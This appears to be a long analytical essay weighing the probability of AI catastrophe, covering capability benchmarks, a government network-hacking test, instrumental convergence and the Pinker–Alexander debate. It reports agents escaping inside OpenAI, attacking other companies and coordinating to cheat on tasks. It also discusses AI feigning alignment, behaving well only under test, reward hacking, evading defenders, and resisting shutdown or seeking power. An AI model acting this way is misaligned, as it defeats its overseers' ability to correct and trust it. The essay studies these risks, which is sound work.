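The post also makes a fair criticism of sceptics, who picture one scenario, often from a film, and call it improbable, even though things could go wrong in a great many ways and any one of them would be enough for a catastrophe.

One commenter thought the conclusion might be defensible but rejected the argument for it. Everyone who believes a claim thinks it follows naturally from the evidence, so by that standard nobody has ever made an extraordinary claim. The premises are also disputable. AI could keep improving without soon surpassing people, and the claim about resources includes assumptions about what an AI would want. Many people also find it far from obvious that nobody could stop an AI.

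Another commenter disputed the third premise on commercial grounds. The commenter argued that a product that ignores its users doesn't sell, so companies have to improve control along with capability, and that today's systems are aligned well enough for what they do. The usual reply is that alignment good enough for a chatbot may be far from enough for a superintelligence. The commenter thought this reply assumes a sudden jump between the two, which isn't obvious either.

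Doubts like these lower the probability of the conclusion without making it tiny. A reader who gives each of the five premises 80 per cent, assuming the ones before it are true, ends at 33 per cent. At 60 per cent each, she ends at about 8 per cent. More seriously, the fifth premise, that nobody can stop a highly intelligent AI, already assumes most of the conclusion that loss of control would be permanent. A sceptic has no reason to grant it without an argument.

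The post also shifts from defending the claim that AI could be harmful, which Marcus and most of the other critics accept, to discussing ruin. The commenter argued more simply that AI risk is an ordinary claim because the average person already believes AI is dangerous. But a popular belief may still have a low prior, and Truzzi judged whether a claim was extraordinary by current scientific theory, not by how familiar it felt.

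By that standard, AI catastrophe is unlike telepathy because no well-tested theory rules it out, but this is a low bar. The philosopher David Thorstad wrote in a 2023 essay in his *Epistemics* series that high existential risk is an extraordinary claim, and that such claims need more support than physical possibility or a few suggestive considerations.

### Whether a near-zero estimate also needs defending

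Cappelen and his co-authors want sceptics to explain how humanity will survive, not only criticize stories about how it will die. They identify four ways it could survive: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity bans the research, the AI's goals keep it from destroying people, or people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Humanity perishes only if all four fail. The chance of that is the product of each one's chance of failing, given that the ones before it have failed.

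The chance of destruction varies enormously with the chance that each safeguard works. If each has a 50 per cent chance of working, the chance of destruction is 6.25 per cent. At 10 per cent each it is about 66 per cent, and at 90 per cent each it is 0.01 per cent. An estimate of one in 10,000 therefore implies great confidence in all four safeguards, even though it looks like modest caution. Someone who is 80 per cent sure that extremely powerful AI will never exist must still be 75 per cent sure of surviving it if it does, to keep the total risk down to 5 per cent.

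Leonard Dung, another philosopher, points out in a commentary that this method overestimates the danger whenever it misses a way to survive. His example is a world where many superhuman AI systems, none of them aligned, stop one another from taking over. Arguments for doom underestimate the danger when they miss ways to die. Dung therefore treats the first method as giving an upper bound and the second a lower bound, and he thinks neither side may assume its view is true until proven otherwise. Svarc (2025) objects in *Defending Alignment* that Cappelen and his colleagues never substantiate their claim that powerful AI would enter destructive conflict with humanity. If he is right, the figure for the third safeguard should be much higher than 50 per cent.

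So Gold's complaint about numbers without data also applies to low estimates such as 0.01 per cent. The mathematician Timothy Gowers similarly thinks that anyone who dismisses the risk because of a basic objection needs an answer to the standard replies. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he describes the debate as layers of arguments, replies and replies to those replies, and admits that until recently his own objections came from the first layer. He is too uncertain to recommend any particular view of the risk.

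Thorstad gives the sceptic's best answer in *The nontrivial probability gambit* (2025), where he denies that a strong claim about the future deserves a probability of 1 per cent merely because nobody has disproved it. His example is the "time of carols" hypothesis, in which all future people spend their lives in bonds while Christmas carols play continuously. He would give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and nobody would expect him to study it first. There are countless such claims, and most of them must be very improbable because they exclude one another. The average probability of a thousand incompatible futures, for example, can't exceed 0.1 per cent.

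Thorstad mainly argues against a more elaborate claim than the AI warnings, namely that existential risk is very high now, will fall by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and will then stay low for a million years or more. Richard Yetter-Chappell, one of the philosophers he was criticizing, replied that his 1 per cent was only illustrative and that the carols were far less credible than the claim in question.

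The argument about incompatible futures is sound, but it works best against detailed stories. "People permanently lose control of AI" covers an enormous range of futures, as does "people stay in control", and we can't tell which range is more probable by counting stories. Someone who puts the probability of permanent loss of control at one in a million has to explain why, much as Bethe did. "Everyone dies by 2036" is far more specific, because it requires that nobody survives and sets a ten-year limit. A sceptic can reasonably start well below 1 per cent until somebody explains why everyone would die, and why so soon.

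## How far capability gains raise the probability

The critics' third premise is that gains in AI capability are not extraordinary evidence of catastrophe. The gains have been large. In March 2025 the best AI models could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. By November 2026 they could complete about half of those that take more than three working days, and AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. In tests published the next month, AI models broke into a simulated company network that British government testers had designed to be secure. How strongly these results count as evidence for loss of control depends on what they measured and on how likely they were in a future where people stay in control.

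### Longer tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks progress with a measure it calls the time horizon. Its researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, most of them in software, and then give the same tasks to an AI model. A model usually succeeds at tasks that people finish quickly and fails at long ones, so the researchers fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the time a person needs. The time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50 per cent. A model with a one-hour horizon therefore completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself takes.

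The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold a year. If the trend continued, the horizon would be about 270 hours in late 2027, or nearly seven working weeks.

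The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR takes the average time of successful human attempts as the exact length of a task, which ignores the people who tried and failed. A pseudonymous blogger, ErnestScribbler (2026), reran the analysis with uncertainty in task lengths included in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person's speed and another's would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a measured 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62. The blogger could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which might also distort the doubling time.

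A tenfold increase in time horizon isn't always the same amount of progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as difficult for AI as tasks that take 30. Moving from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the earlier progress was smaller than it looked, but the gains since March 2025 began above the two-to-30-minute range.

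Benchmark tasks may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares METR-based estimates of the length of task AI can complete with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about AI's performance on their own staff's work. At the stricter standard of 80 per cent success, the METR-based estimate for the best models of early September was 26.7 hours, while the companies' figures were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. When Naam compared the same models, the gap narrowed to a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. The 26.7-hour figure was reconstructed from a general index of capability. Critics have told Naam that the index may not suit this purpose and that some of the staff's tasks may have been impossible, but these problems would have to account for a very large gap.

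Some tasks in METR's new suite call for judgement. In one, AI models designed evaluations, and the METR staff who scored them considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models are improving on such tasks too. METR rates newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

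The unevenness probably comes from how developers train models. They use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI, a research group, found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics and warned that it may not extend to work that is harder to check. An AI that had escaped and was trying to stay free would constantly face problems whose answers can't be checked quickly, such as whom to trust and when to stay hidden.

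METR has also used internal data from Anthropic to study whether AI is speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarizes METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI itself is probably responsible for most of the acceleration. If that is right, a modest form of recursive self-improvement has begun. But outsiders cannot properly check the finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

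### A network with no planted way in

Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute bear more directly on control. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published by the institute, describes attacks on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, the institute built the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. Unlike in earlier simulations, the testers planted no weak route for models to find, so a model had to discover its own way in, carry out many steps in sequence and recover when one failed.

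OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs without human help. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen before in its simulations. As recently as April, the institute had reported the first success by any model against a small, weakly defended network, a much easier target.

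The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what the public versions would do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists other limits. Zero Energy was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup mistake gave the models more internal access than the testers intended, as if they already had a foothold in the network, though they had no login details. Automated security controls were running, but no security team was watching. The institute still calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because passing a test doesn't show the most a model can do.

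For loss of control, the lack of defenders matters most. An AI that broke out of a company's systems would have to avoid detection or keep going after people noticed it, and Zero Energy tested neither. The security company Irregular tested something closer to this in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra scored 52 per cent on evasion challenges, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 per cent, even though Astra was clearly better at finding and exploiting flaws. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, although it may set a higher standard for "hardened" than the institute does.

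Testers also told the models to break in, so the results are evidence about capability but provide almost no evidence about whether the models would break in without being told to.

### Proofs that a computer can check

AI can now do mathematics that almost no person can. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes two results from 2026. AI systems solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, and a computer checked the proof. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's model Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Others have independently verified that proof. Williams, a philosopher sceptical of forecasts of imminent superintelligence, thinks this proof may be the most important advance in mathematics in a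 century.

These proofs are strong evidence against the view that AI can only rearrange what people have already worked out. They are weaker evidence that AI could defeat people who were trying to stop it. A mathematical problem doesn't change in response to a failed attempt, and a wrong proof wastes only the prover's time. A person also took part in the work on the Riemann hypothesis. Formal proofs are perhaps the easiest intellectual work to check, so reinforcement learning should work best in mathematics.

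### What the gains rule out

The critics are right that recent capability gains do little to show whether people would keep or lose control of AI that became extremely capable by 2036. In both cases, time horizons would have risen along the way, models would have passed hard hacking tests, and mathematicians would have received proofs from machines. Because these gains were about equally probable in either case, the likelihood ratio between the two is close to 1.

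Capability gains do raise the probability of catastrophe, because they make it less likely that AI will stall before anyone can build a superintelligence. If AI had stalled, people would have been safe from a superintelligence, but gains as large as those of 2026 would have been much less likely. Similarly, a full reservoir isn't evidence that the dam above a town is cracked, but it does rule out the possibility that there is no water to flood the town.

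### A chain of four factors

To see how much this matters, suppose someone divides the forecast into four steps and gives each a probability, assuming that the steps before it have happened. The numbers are only an illustration:

1. AI becomes capable enough to escape human control and do vast harm: 0.2
2. It has hostile or wayward aims: 0.3
3. Containment fails: 0.3
4. Catastrophe follows: 0.5

Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.009, or 0.9 per cent. If this person raises the probability of sufficient capability from 0.2 to 0.9 because of the recent gains, the total rises to about 4 per cent. While the other three factors stay fixed, no benchmark result can raise the total above 4.5 per cent, because even complete certainty about capability would give 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.045.

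Raising the probability of sufficient capability from 0.2 to 0.9 takes strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 36, because the odds rise from 1:4 to 9:1. The same evidence has a likelihood ratio of only 4.6 for catastrophe. The person initially gave a 99.1 per cent probability to there being no catastrophe. Of this, 80 percentage points were for futures in which AI never becomes capable enough, and capability gains can make those improbable. The other 19.1 points were for futures in which AI does become capable enough but something else prevents disaster, and capability gains are just as likely in those futures as in ones that end in catastrophe. Even perfect evidence of sufficient capability would have a likelihood ratio of only 5.2 for catastrophe.

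On these numbers, the capability gains multiply the probability by about 4.5, which is more than the critics allow. But that still leaves it far short of Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent. To reach his figure, the three later factors would have to multiply to more than 0.1, over twice their value here. His admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence therefore supports his figure more than any test score could.

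A capability factor of 0.9 may also be too high. "Capable enough" means able to escape people who are trying to prevent it, but the tests left out active defenders and most work that calls for judgement. With a likelihood ratio of 6 instead of 36, the gains would raise the capability factor only to 0.6 and the total to 2.7 per cent.

Hubinger was talking about a decade, so timing matters too. Fast progress makes it more likely that AI will become capable enough by 2036, even for someone who always thought it would get there eventually. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examines how much METR's findings at Anthropic should change such forecasts. He now thinks it much more likely that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but he is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence.

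Davidson reaches the second conclusion by splitting the feedback loop into stages. More capable models do more research work, and this work adds to the total research effort, which produces more capable models. The recent speed-up persuaded him that better models add much more research work than he had thought. It only slightly changed his view of how far extra work helps when researchers also need computing power for experiments. Progress has doubled in speed without a shortage of computing power stopping it, which rules out the most pessimistic views of that shortage, but it could still become severe later.

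### Who should change their minds

The gains should matter most to people who doubted that AI could advance this far. The three people in the table below differ only in their starting estimate of capability. They agree about aims, containment and harm, and all assign the gains a likelihood ratio of 36 for sufficient capability.

| Probability of sufficient capability, before | After | Probability of catastrophe, before | After |
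|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.09% | 1.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.997 | 4.1% | 4.5% |

The strong sceptic should multiply her estimate of the probability of catastrophe by about 21, while someone who already expected very capable AI should barely change theirs. Newport, for instance, doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, so he has more reason to revise his estimate than a critic who accepted rapid progress all along but doubts that it would end in disaster.

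Reactions to METR's finding at Anthropic followed this pattern. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up either. He made only minor revisions to his own forecasts because he had already made the major ones. In a later post, *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) suggests that many of the people who suddenly shortened their forecasts were correcting an earlier failure to take Anthropic and OpenAI at their word. If so, a wave of revisions in November partly reflects how slowly people had reacted before, and it would be a mistake to count it as evidence beyond METR's report.

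### When the other factors move

The ceiling of 4.5 per cent assumes that the estimates for aims, containment and harm stay fixed, but the same capability gains can change them, most clearly the one for containment. That estimate, 0.3, averages over AI systems that could only just escape and systems far more able than the people guarding them, so evidence that AI will go well past the threshold should raise it. Zero Energy is relevant to containment too, because the models found routes into the network that its designers had not planned. Fast progress also leaves defenders less time to find such routes first.

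Defenders can use the same skills. After Anthropic discovered how well its Mythos model could hack, it set up Project Glasswing to head off a cybersecurity crisis. Williams notes that AI has found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software this year. Once developers repair these flaws, an escaped agent can't use them.

It is harder to predict how capability gains affect a model's aims. A more capable model can better understand what people want. It can also find more ways to earn a reward without doing the task, and it may recognize a test and behave well only during it. The table shows how far such changes could move the total once the probability of sufficient capability has reached 0.9.

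| What changes | Wayward aims | Containment fails | Catastrophe follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only capability | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 4.1% |
| Defenders gain more than attackers | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.4% |
| Attackers gain more than defenders | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.8% |
| Attackers gain more, and aims get worse | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 11.3% |

A large gain in capability raises the total only slightly above the original 0.9 per cent if defenders benefit most, but takes it past Hubinger's 10 per cent if containment and aims both get worse. Anyone who argues from rapid progress to a figure that high is assuming something about aims and containment, and needs to defend that assumption separately.

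### Predictions made in advance

Recent capability gains could still make people who warn of loss of control more credible if they predicted the gains and their critics did not. But an event doesn't support a theory that would have fit the opposite outcome equally well.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that the best-known theory of AI catastrophe cannot be tested. They run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI, and they are criticizing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that current training methods will give AI systems alien preferences, and that once these systems are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Barnett and his colleagues agree that demanding an existing hostile superintelligence as proof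 would be unreasonable, but they ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about the weaker systems people can already study.

Barnett and his colleagues object that Yudkowsky and Soares cite alarming behaviour in today's models as support, but dismiss friendly behaviour as uninformative because developers trained the models to seem friendly. Barnett's group compares this to suspecting a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. She might be generous or planning to poison everyone, and a suspicious enough theory can fit either possibility.

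Probability theory supports part of this complaint. If bad behaviour is evidence for a theory, good behaviour must be evidence against it. Suppose a certain kind of misbehaviour has a 60 per cent chance of appearing if the theory is true and a 30 per cent chance if it is false. Seeing it doubles the odds that the theory is true, and not seeing it multiplies them by 40 ÷ 70, or about 0.57. But the two effects can differ greatly in size. If the chances are 5 per cent and 0.5 per cent, seeing the misbehaviour multiplies the odds by ten, while not seeing it lowers them by less than 5 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore treat friendly chatbots as very weak evidence against their theory, provided they also accept that the theory implies visible misbehaviour is rare at this stage.

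Barnett and his colleagues are not entirely consistent either. They write that the theory would most naturally predict that people would often catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, which rarely if ever happens. If the theory does predict that, it is falsifiable and has failed a test. The book's reply is that the decisive test comes only when an AI is strong enough to win. That may be true, but if the main test comes so late, nothing that happens before then can give the theory much support.

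In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) review the year since the book came out. They describe programming agents that took over hours of work, hacking ability in Mythos that they compare with a nation state's, and agents that got loose inside OpenAI in May and attacked other companies in July. The growth in ability is only weak evidence for the book's view over rival views, because many people who expected no catastrophe also expected AI to improve. The escapes are more relevant, but they also fit more than one theory. According to the review, the agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. Barnett and his colleagues had listed reward hacking, a form of cheating, among the most plausible future risks, though nothing in their essay suggests that they expected it to reach other companies' systems.

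Yudkowsky's older forecasts don't help his case. According to the Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025), he once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". That failed forecast is a reason to distrust his dates, and perhaps his confidence in general. The reviewer adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right.

Sceptics of AI progress also have a poor record. Williams recounts that in a 2022 tournament, a group of forecasters with proven skill gave AI only a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. That result favours a forecaster who had given it 23 per cent over the group by a likelihood ratio of ten. Williams contrasts the group with Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2021 account of how AI would develop up to 2026 has proved surprisingly accurate.

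Well-informed people have also both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had found arguments for very fast progress that year fairly compelling. On those arguments, the time horizon might have reached eight hours by August, but it did not come close. The next year he expected a small speed-up in research, and METR found a large one.

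A single forecast can be too slow by one measure and too fast by another. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, describes companies automating their own research and soon building superintelligence. According to Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, research has already sped up as much as the scenario predicted for about March 2027. But Naam calculates that the scenario's task lengths are more than 100 times what OpenAI and Google report for their staff's real work. Supporters and critics can each cite the measure that suits them, which is a good reason to specify the measure before the results arrive.

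Williams takes a middle position he calls responsible scepticism. He starts from the Sagan rule and doubts that recursive self-improvement will be as fast, or superintelligence as powerful, as believers expect. But he thinks the best sceptical arguments challenge only the speed and scale of change, not its direction. He knows of no argument that settles the matter, so he thinks sceptics must allow that the other side may be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

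That seems a fair reading of the forecasting record on capability, but the record doesn't cover the later steps in the argument, because nobody has yet had the chance to be right or wrong about whether people can control an AI much more capable than themselves. Someone who forecasts test scores well may have no special insight into the consequences of those capabilities. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, complains that extinction scenarios typically devote tens of thousands of words to the computer science of a misaligned superintelligence and only two or three vague paragraphs to how it would kill everyone.

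## The steps between capability and catastrophe

An AI could be capable of proving any theorem and breaking into any computer network without ever harming anyone. To cause a catastrophe, it would also need a reason to act against people and the ability to defeat them in a physical world that they built and still run. Many of the September warnings also depend on recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI will speed up its own development. Test scores are only indirect evidence about these steps, so each needs its own argument.

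### Why an AI might seek power

The best-known argument about motive is that even a machine with a modest goal could resist shutdown and seek resources to achieve it. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro considered a robot built only to play chess, with no special precautions. If the robot reasoned well about how to win, it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because it can't win games while it is off. It would also try to get more computing power, because that would improve its play. Omohundro expected such tendencies in advanced AI of any design unless the designers deliberately counteracted them.

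The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals would pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, protecting their goals from change and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a sceptical talk about Bostrom's book of that name, summarises the argument as ending with a machine that pursues its goals by manipulating people or using their bodies as raw material.

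*The Problem* (2025) is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Its argument starts from the work companies want AI to do. Long real-world projects keep running into surprises, so an AI that can finish one has to anticipate obstacles, change its plans and keep going. MIRI calls this goal-oriented behaviour, whether or not the AI has anything like a human desire. For example, the chess program Stockfish keeps playing to win whatever its opponent does, and changes tactics at once when the opponent blocks a plan.

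If an AI's goal is to move a ball up a hill, a person who gets in the way is an obstacle, just as a wall would be. So is anyone who tries to switch the AI off or give it a different goal, because either would leave the ball at the bottom. On this view, the persistence that makes an AI useful also leads it to work against people who interfere.

MIRI adds that developers can't reliably choose the goal, because training shapes an AI's behaviour without directly setting what it pursues. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but it gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food, which once guided them to good nutrition and now leads them to junk food. Training may likewise leave an AI with a goal that resembles the intended one only under training conditions.

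How strongly a goal favours power depends on the goal. Suppose an AI can either comply with people or try to seize control. Complying achieves an amount *C* of whatever it is pursuing, a successful seizure achieves *V*, and a failed one achieves nothing. If *p* is the chance of success, an AI that cared only about the expected amount would make the attempt when

*p* > *C* ÷ *V*

Suppose an AI's goal is to prove one particular theorem. Complying gives it a 95 per cent chance of proving the theorem, and controlling all the world's computers would give it 99 per cent. Trying to take control is then worthwhile only if the attempt is more than about 96 per cent likely to succeed. But if the goal is to prove as many theorems as possible, and controlling those computers would yield a thousand times as many as complying would, any chance of success above 0.1 per cent is enough. A goal with no upper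 limit is therefore far more dangerous than one that an AI can finish. Capability can also affect motive, because a more capable AI has a better chance of taking control.

But the formula assumes that the AI cares only about the amount it achieves, and people who finish long projects care about other things too. A contractor may spend three years building a hospital, working around late deliveries and bad weather, and still stop when a court orders it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that an AI with alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. If he is right, developers don't have to give an AI a full set of human values, and a dependable willingness to accept correction might be enough.

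MIRI would reply that developers have no way to check for that willingness. An AI can act docile when it is convenient without being docile, and training rewards only the behaviour. The contractor also knows that the police would enforce the court's order, and developers can't safely test whether an AI would still obey if they couldn't stop it.

Arepo (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* that the idea is too vague to have made real predictions, and that even under its best interpretation it describes AI behaviour poorly. The first objection is largely fair. "Almost any goal" covers every goal someone could imagine, whereas training produces a much narrower range, and nobody knows how many of those goals are open-ended. Still, the idea implies that capable agents will sometimes work around attempts to stop them even if nobody trained them to, and people can look for this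 behaviour.

### The exchange between Pinker and Alexander

The psychologist Steven Pinker, a prominent critic of this argument, wrote in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that it confuses intelligence with motivation. He defines intelligence as the ability to find means to an end, and says the end has to come from somewhere else. In his view, humans combine intelligence with a desire to dominate because they evolved in competition with one another, a history that designed machines don't share. In a 2022 debate he mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". Readers of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* objected that he had overlooked instrumental convergence.

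The readers were right that the argument doesn't need any such lust. Bostrom agrees with Pinker that intelligence doesn't determine goals, and thinks almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. They disagree about what happens once a very capable system has a goal, even one that looks harmless. Pinker's observation about evolution gives good reason to doubt that an AI would enjoy power, but much less reason to doubt that it would find power useful.

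Pinker most often criticises the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips. In the 2018 book he called the story self-refuting, because an AI clever enough to take over the world would also be clever enough to understand what its makers meant. But understanding what people want is different from caring about it. As MIRI notes, an AI could give the answers its developers want on an ethics test without sharing their values. MIRI also regards badly worded goals as a secondary danger, because developers can't yet reliably give an AI any goal they specify, even a badly worded one.

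Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes Pinker as saying that people who fear AI build long chains of abstract reasoning out of one dubious assumption after another, with too little attention to psychology, evolutionary biology or the history of technology. The remark came from an email discussion that Richard Hanania published in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*.

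The 2026 exchange began on 20 September, when the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Alexander said Pinker had called people like him paranoid and preposterous for long enough. Pinker (2026) declined on 26 September in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, writing that formal debates reward clever put-downs and turn complex questions into a choice between two sides. He apologized for any offence but stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous.

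In his letter, Pinker objected to treating intelligence as a quantity of power that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing superintelligence. In his view, an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) answered on 6 October that he needed no special theory of intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that later models will be more intelligent still and at some point surpass people. He granted that progress will level off eventually, but saw no good reason to expect that to happen just below human ability.

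Alexander also reviewed Pinker's forecasts. In 2022, language models couldn't reliably count the trophies on a table after someone put down two and then another. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 counted the trophies correctly. In 2023, Pinker noted that models couldn't infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. By October 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem.

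This record is a good reason to distrust Pinker's predictions about what AI will be unable to do. Alexander's evidence that intelligence is a single quantity is weaker. He cites studies that found a common factor behind the mental abilities of rats and primates, and he observes that the AI models best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events. But new models have more data and computing power than old ones, so they would improve at many skills together even if those skills had little else in common. Pinker's picture of uneven ability also fits METR's finding that models lag on work that is hard to check.

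Comparing generations of models does not answer Pinker's point about observation and experiment either. An AI that surpassed every human scientist would still have to learn many things by experiment. That would slow it down, though people have changed the world a great deal under the same limit.

Pinker (2026) returned to the subject on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* He opened with one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, in which a superintelligence pretends to be aligned, brings an age of prosperity and then exterminates people because they are in its way. He noted that the authors had called 2027 the most likely year when they published the scenario, and that 2027 was only about six weeks away. This is a little unfair, because the scenario places the deaths in mid-2030, and Pinker acknowledged that the authors' median estimates were later than 2027.

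In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire that awards each man points, Robbins (2026) finds that Alexander and Pinker agree on a good deal. Both think that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. But Pinker thinks AI's reliance on people for chips and electricity is insurance against an apocalypse, while Alexander expects people to hand power over to AI. Pinker also dismissed numerical estimates of doom, including Alexander's, as "moods with decimal points".

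According to Robbins, Alexander believes that a machine can have goals beyond what its builders intended. That is more relevant to motive than anything about intelligence in general. But an unintended goal might lead to nothing worse than cheating on a test, so the claim that machines would seek power over people needs a further argument. The exchange didn't settle whether they would, since Alexander's evidence of rapid improvement doesn't establish it and Pinker's distinction between intelligence and motivation leaves it possible.

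### Whether AI research by AI would run away

Recursive self-improvement matters because it could shorten the time people have to discover and correct an AI's bad goals. The mathematician I. J. Good described this process in the 1960s as an intelligence explosion. MIRI cites Go as a precedent for a sudden rise in capability. Within a year, programs went from never beating a professional to never losing to the best ones, and a later program, AlphaGo Zero, learned through three days of self-play to play far better than any human.

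Go is an easy case because the rules determine who won and a program can play millions of games against itself. An AI researcher often has to choose between experiments that take weeks, with no score for judging which choice was better.

Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, thinks that appeals to self-improvement avoid the hard question of how to build a superintelligence. He writes that nobody knows how, or whether it is possible, and that making language models larger will not be nearly enough. When AI companies say that their models will work out the rest, he thinks they are repeating a story that Silicon Valley futurists have told since the 1960s.

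Newport is right that "the AI will work it out" doesn't describe a method, though the age of the idea isn't evidence either way. His stronger claim, that many key innovations are still missing, is harder to assess because he gives no way to count them. One of his readers replied that the best models scored no more than 2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a difficult test of non-verbal reasoning, early in 2026 and had solved it by September. Developers also give models new abilities by training them, not by designing each ability, so they could produce a superintelligence without understanding how to program one.

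The AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes a more detailed objection in his newsletter, Interconnects. He accepts that AI now helps to build AI, but he expects "lossy self-improvement", in which much of the potential gain is lost. He argues that people still have to make decisions and divide scarce resources within a company, and that models are superhuman at mathematics and some programming but remain weak at intuition, creativity and other kinds of reasoning. He also sees AI research assistants as one more way to use computing power to develop a model, and he thinks the returns are lower than insiders believe.

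Bottlenecks limit how much AI can speed up AI development. Suppose a new generation of models takes ten months, of which eight are work that AI could do and two are decisions and training runs that it can't speed up. If AI does its share ten times as fast, the generation takes 0.8 + 2 = 2.8 months, which is about 3.6 times as fast as before. If AI does its share instantly, the generation still takes two months, so development can be at most five times as fast.

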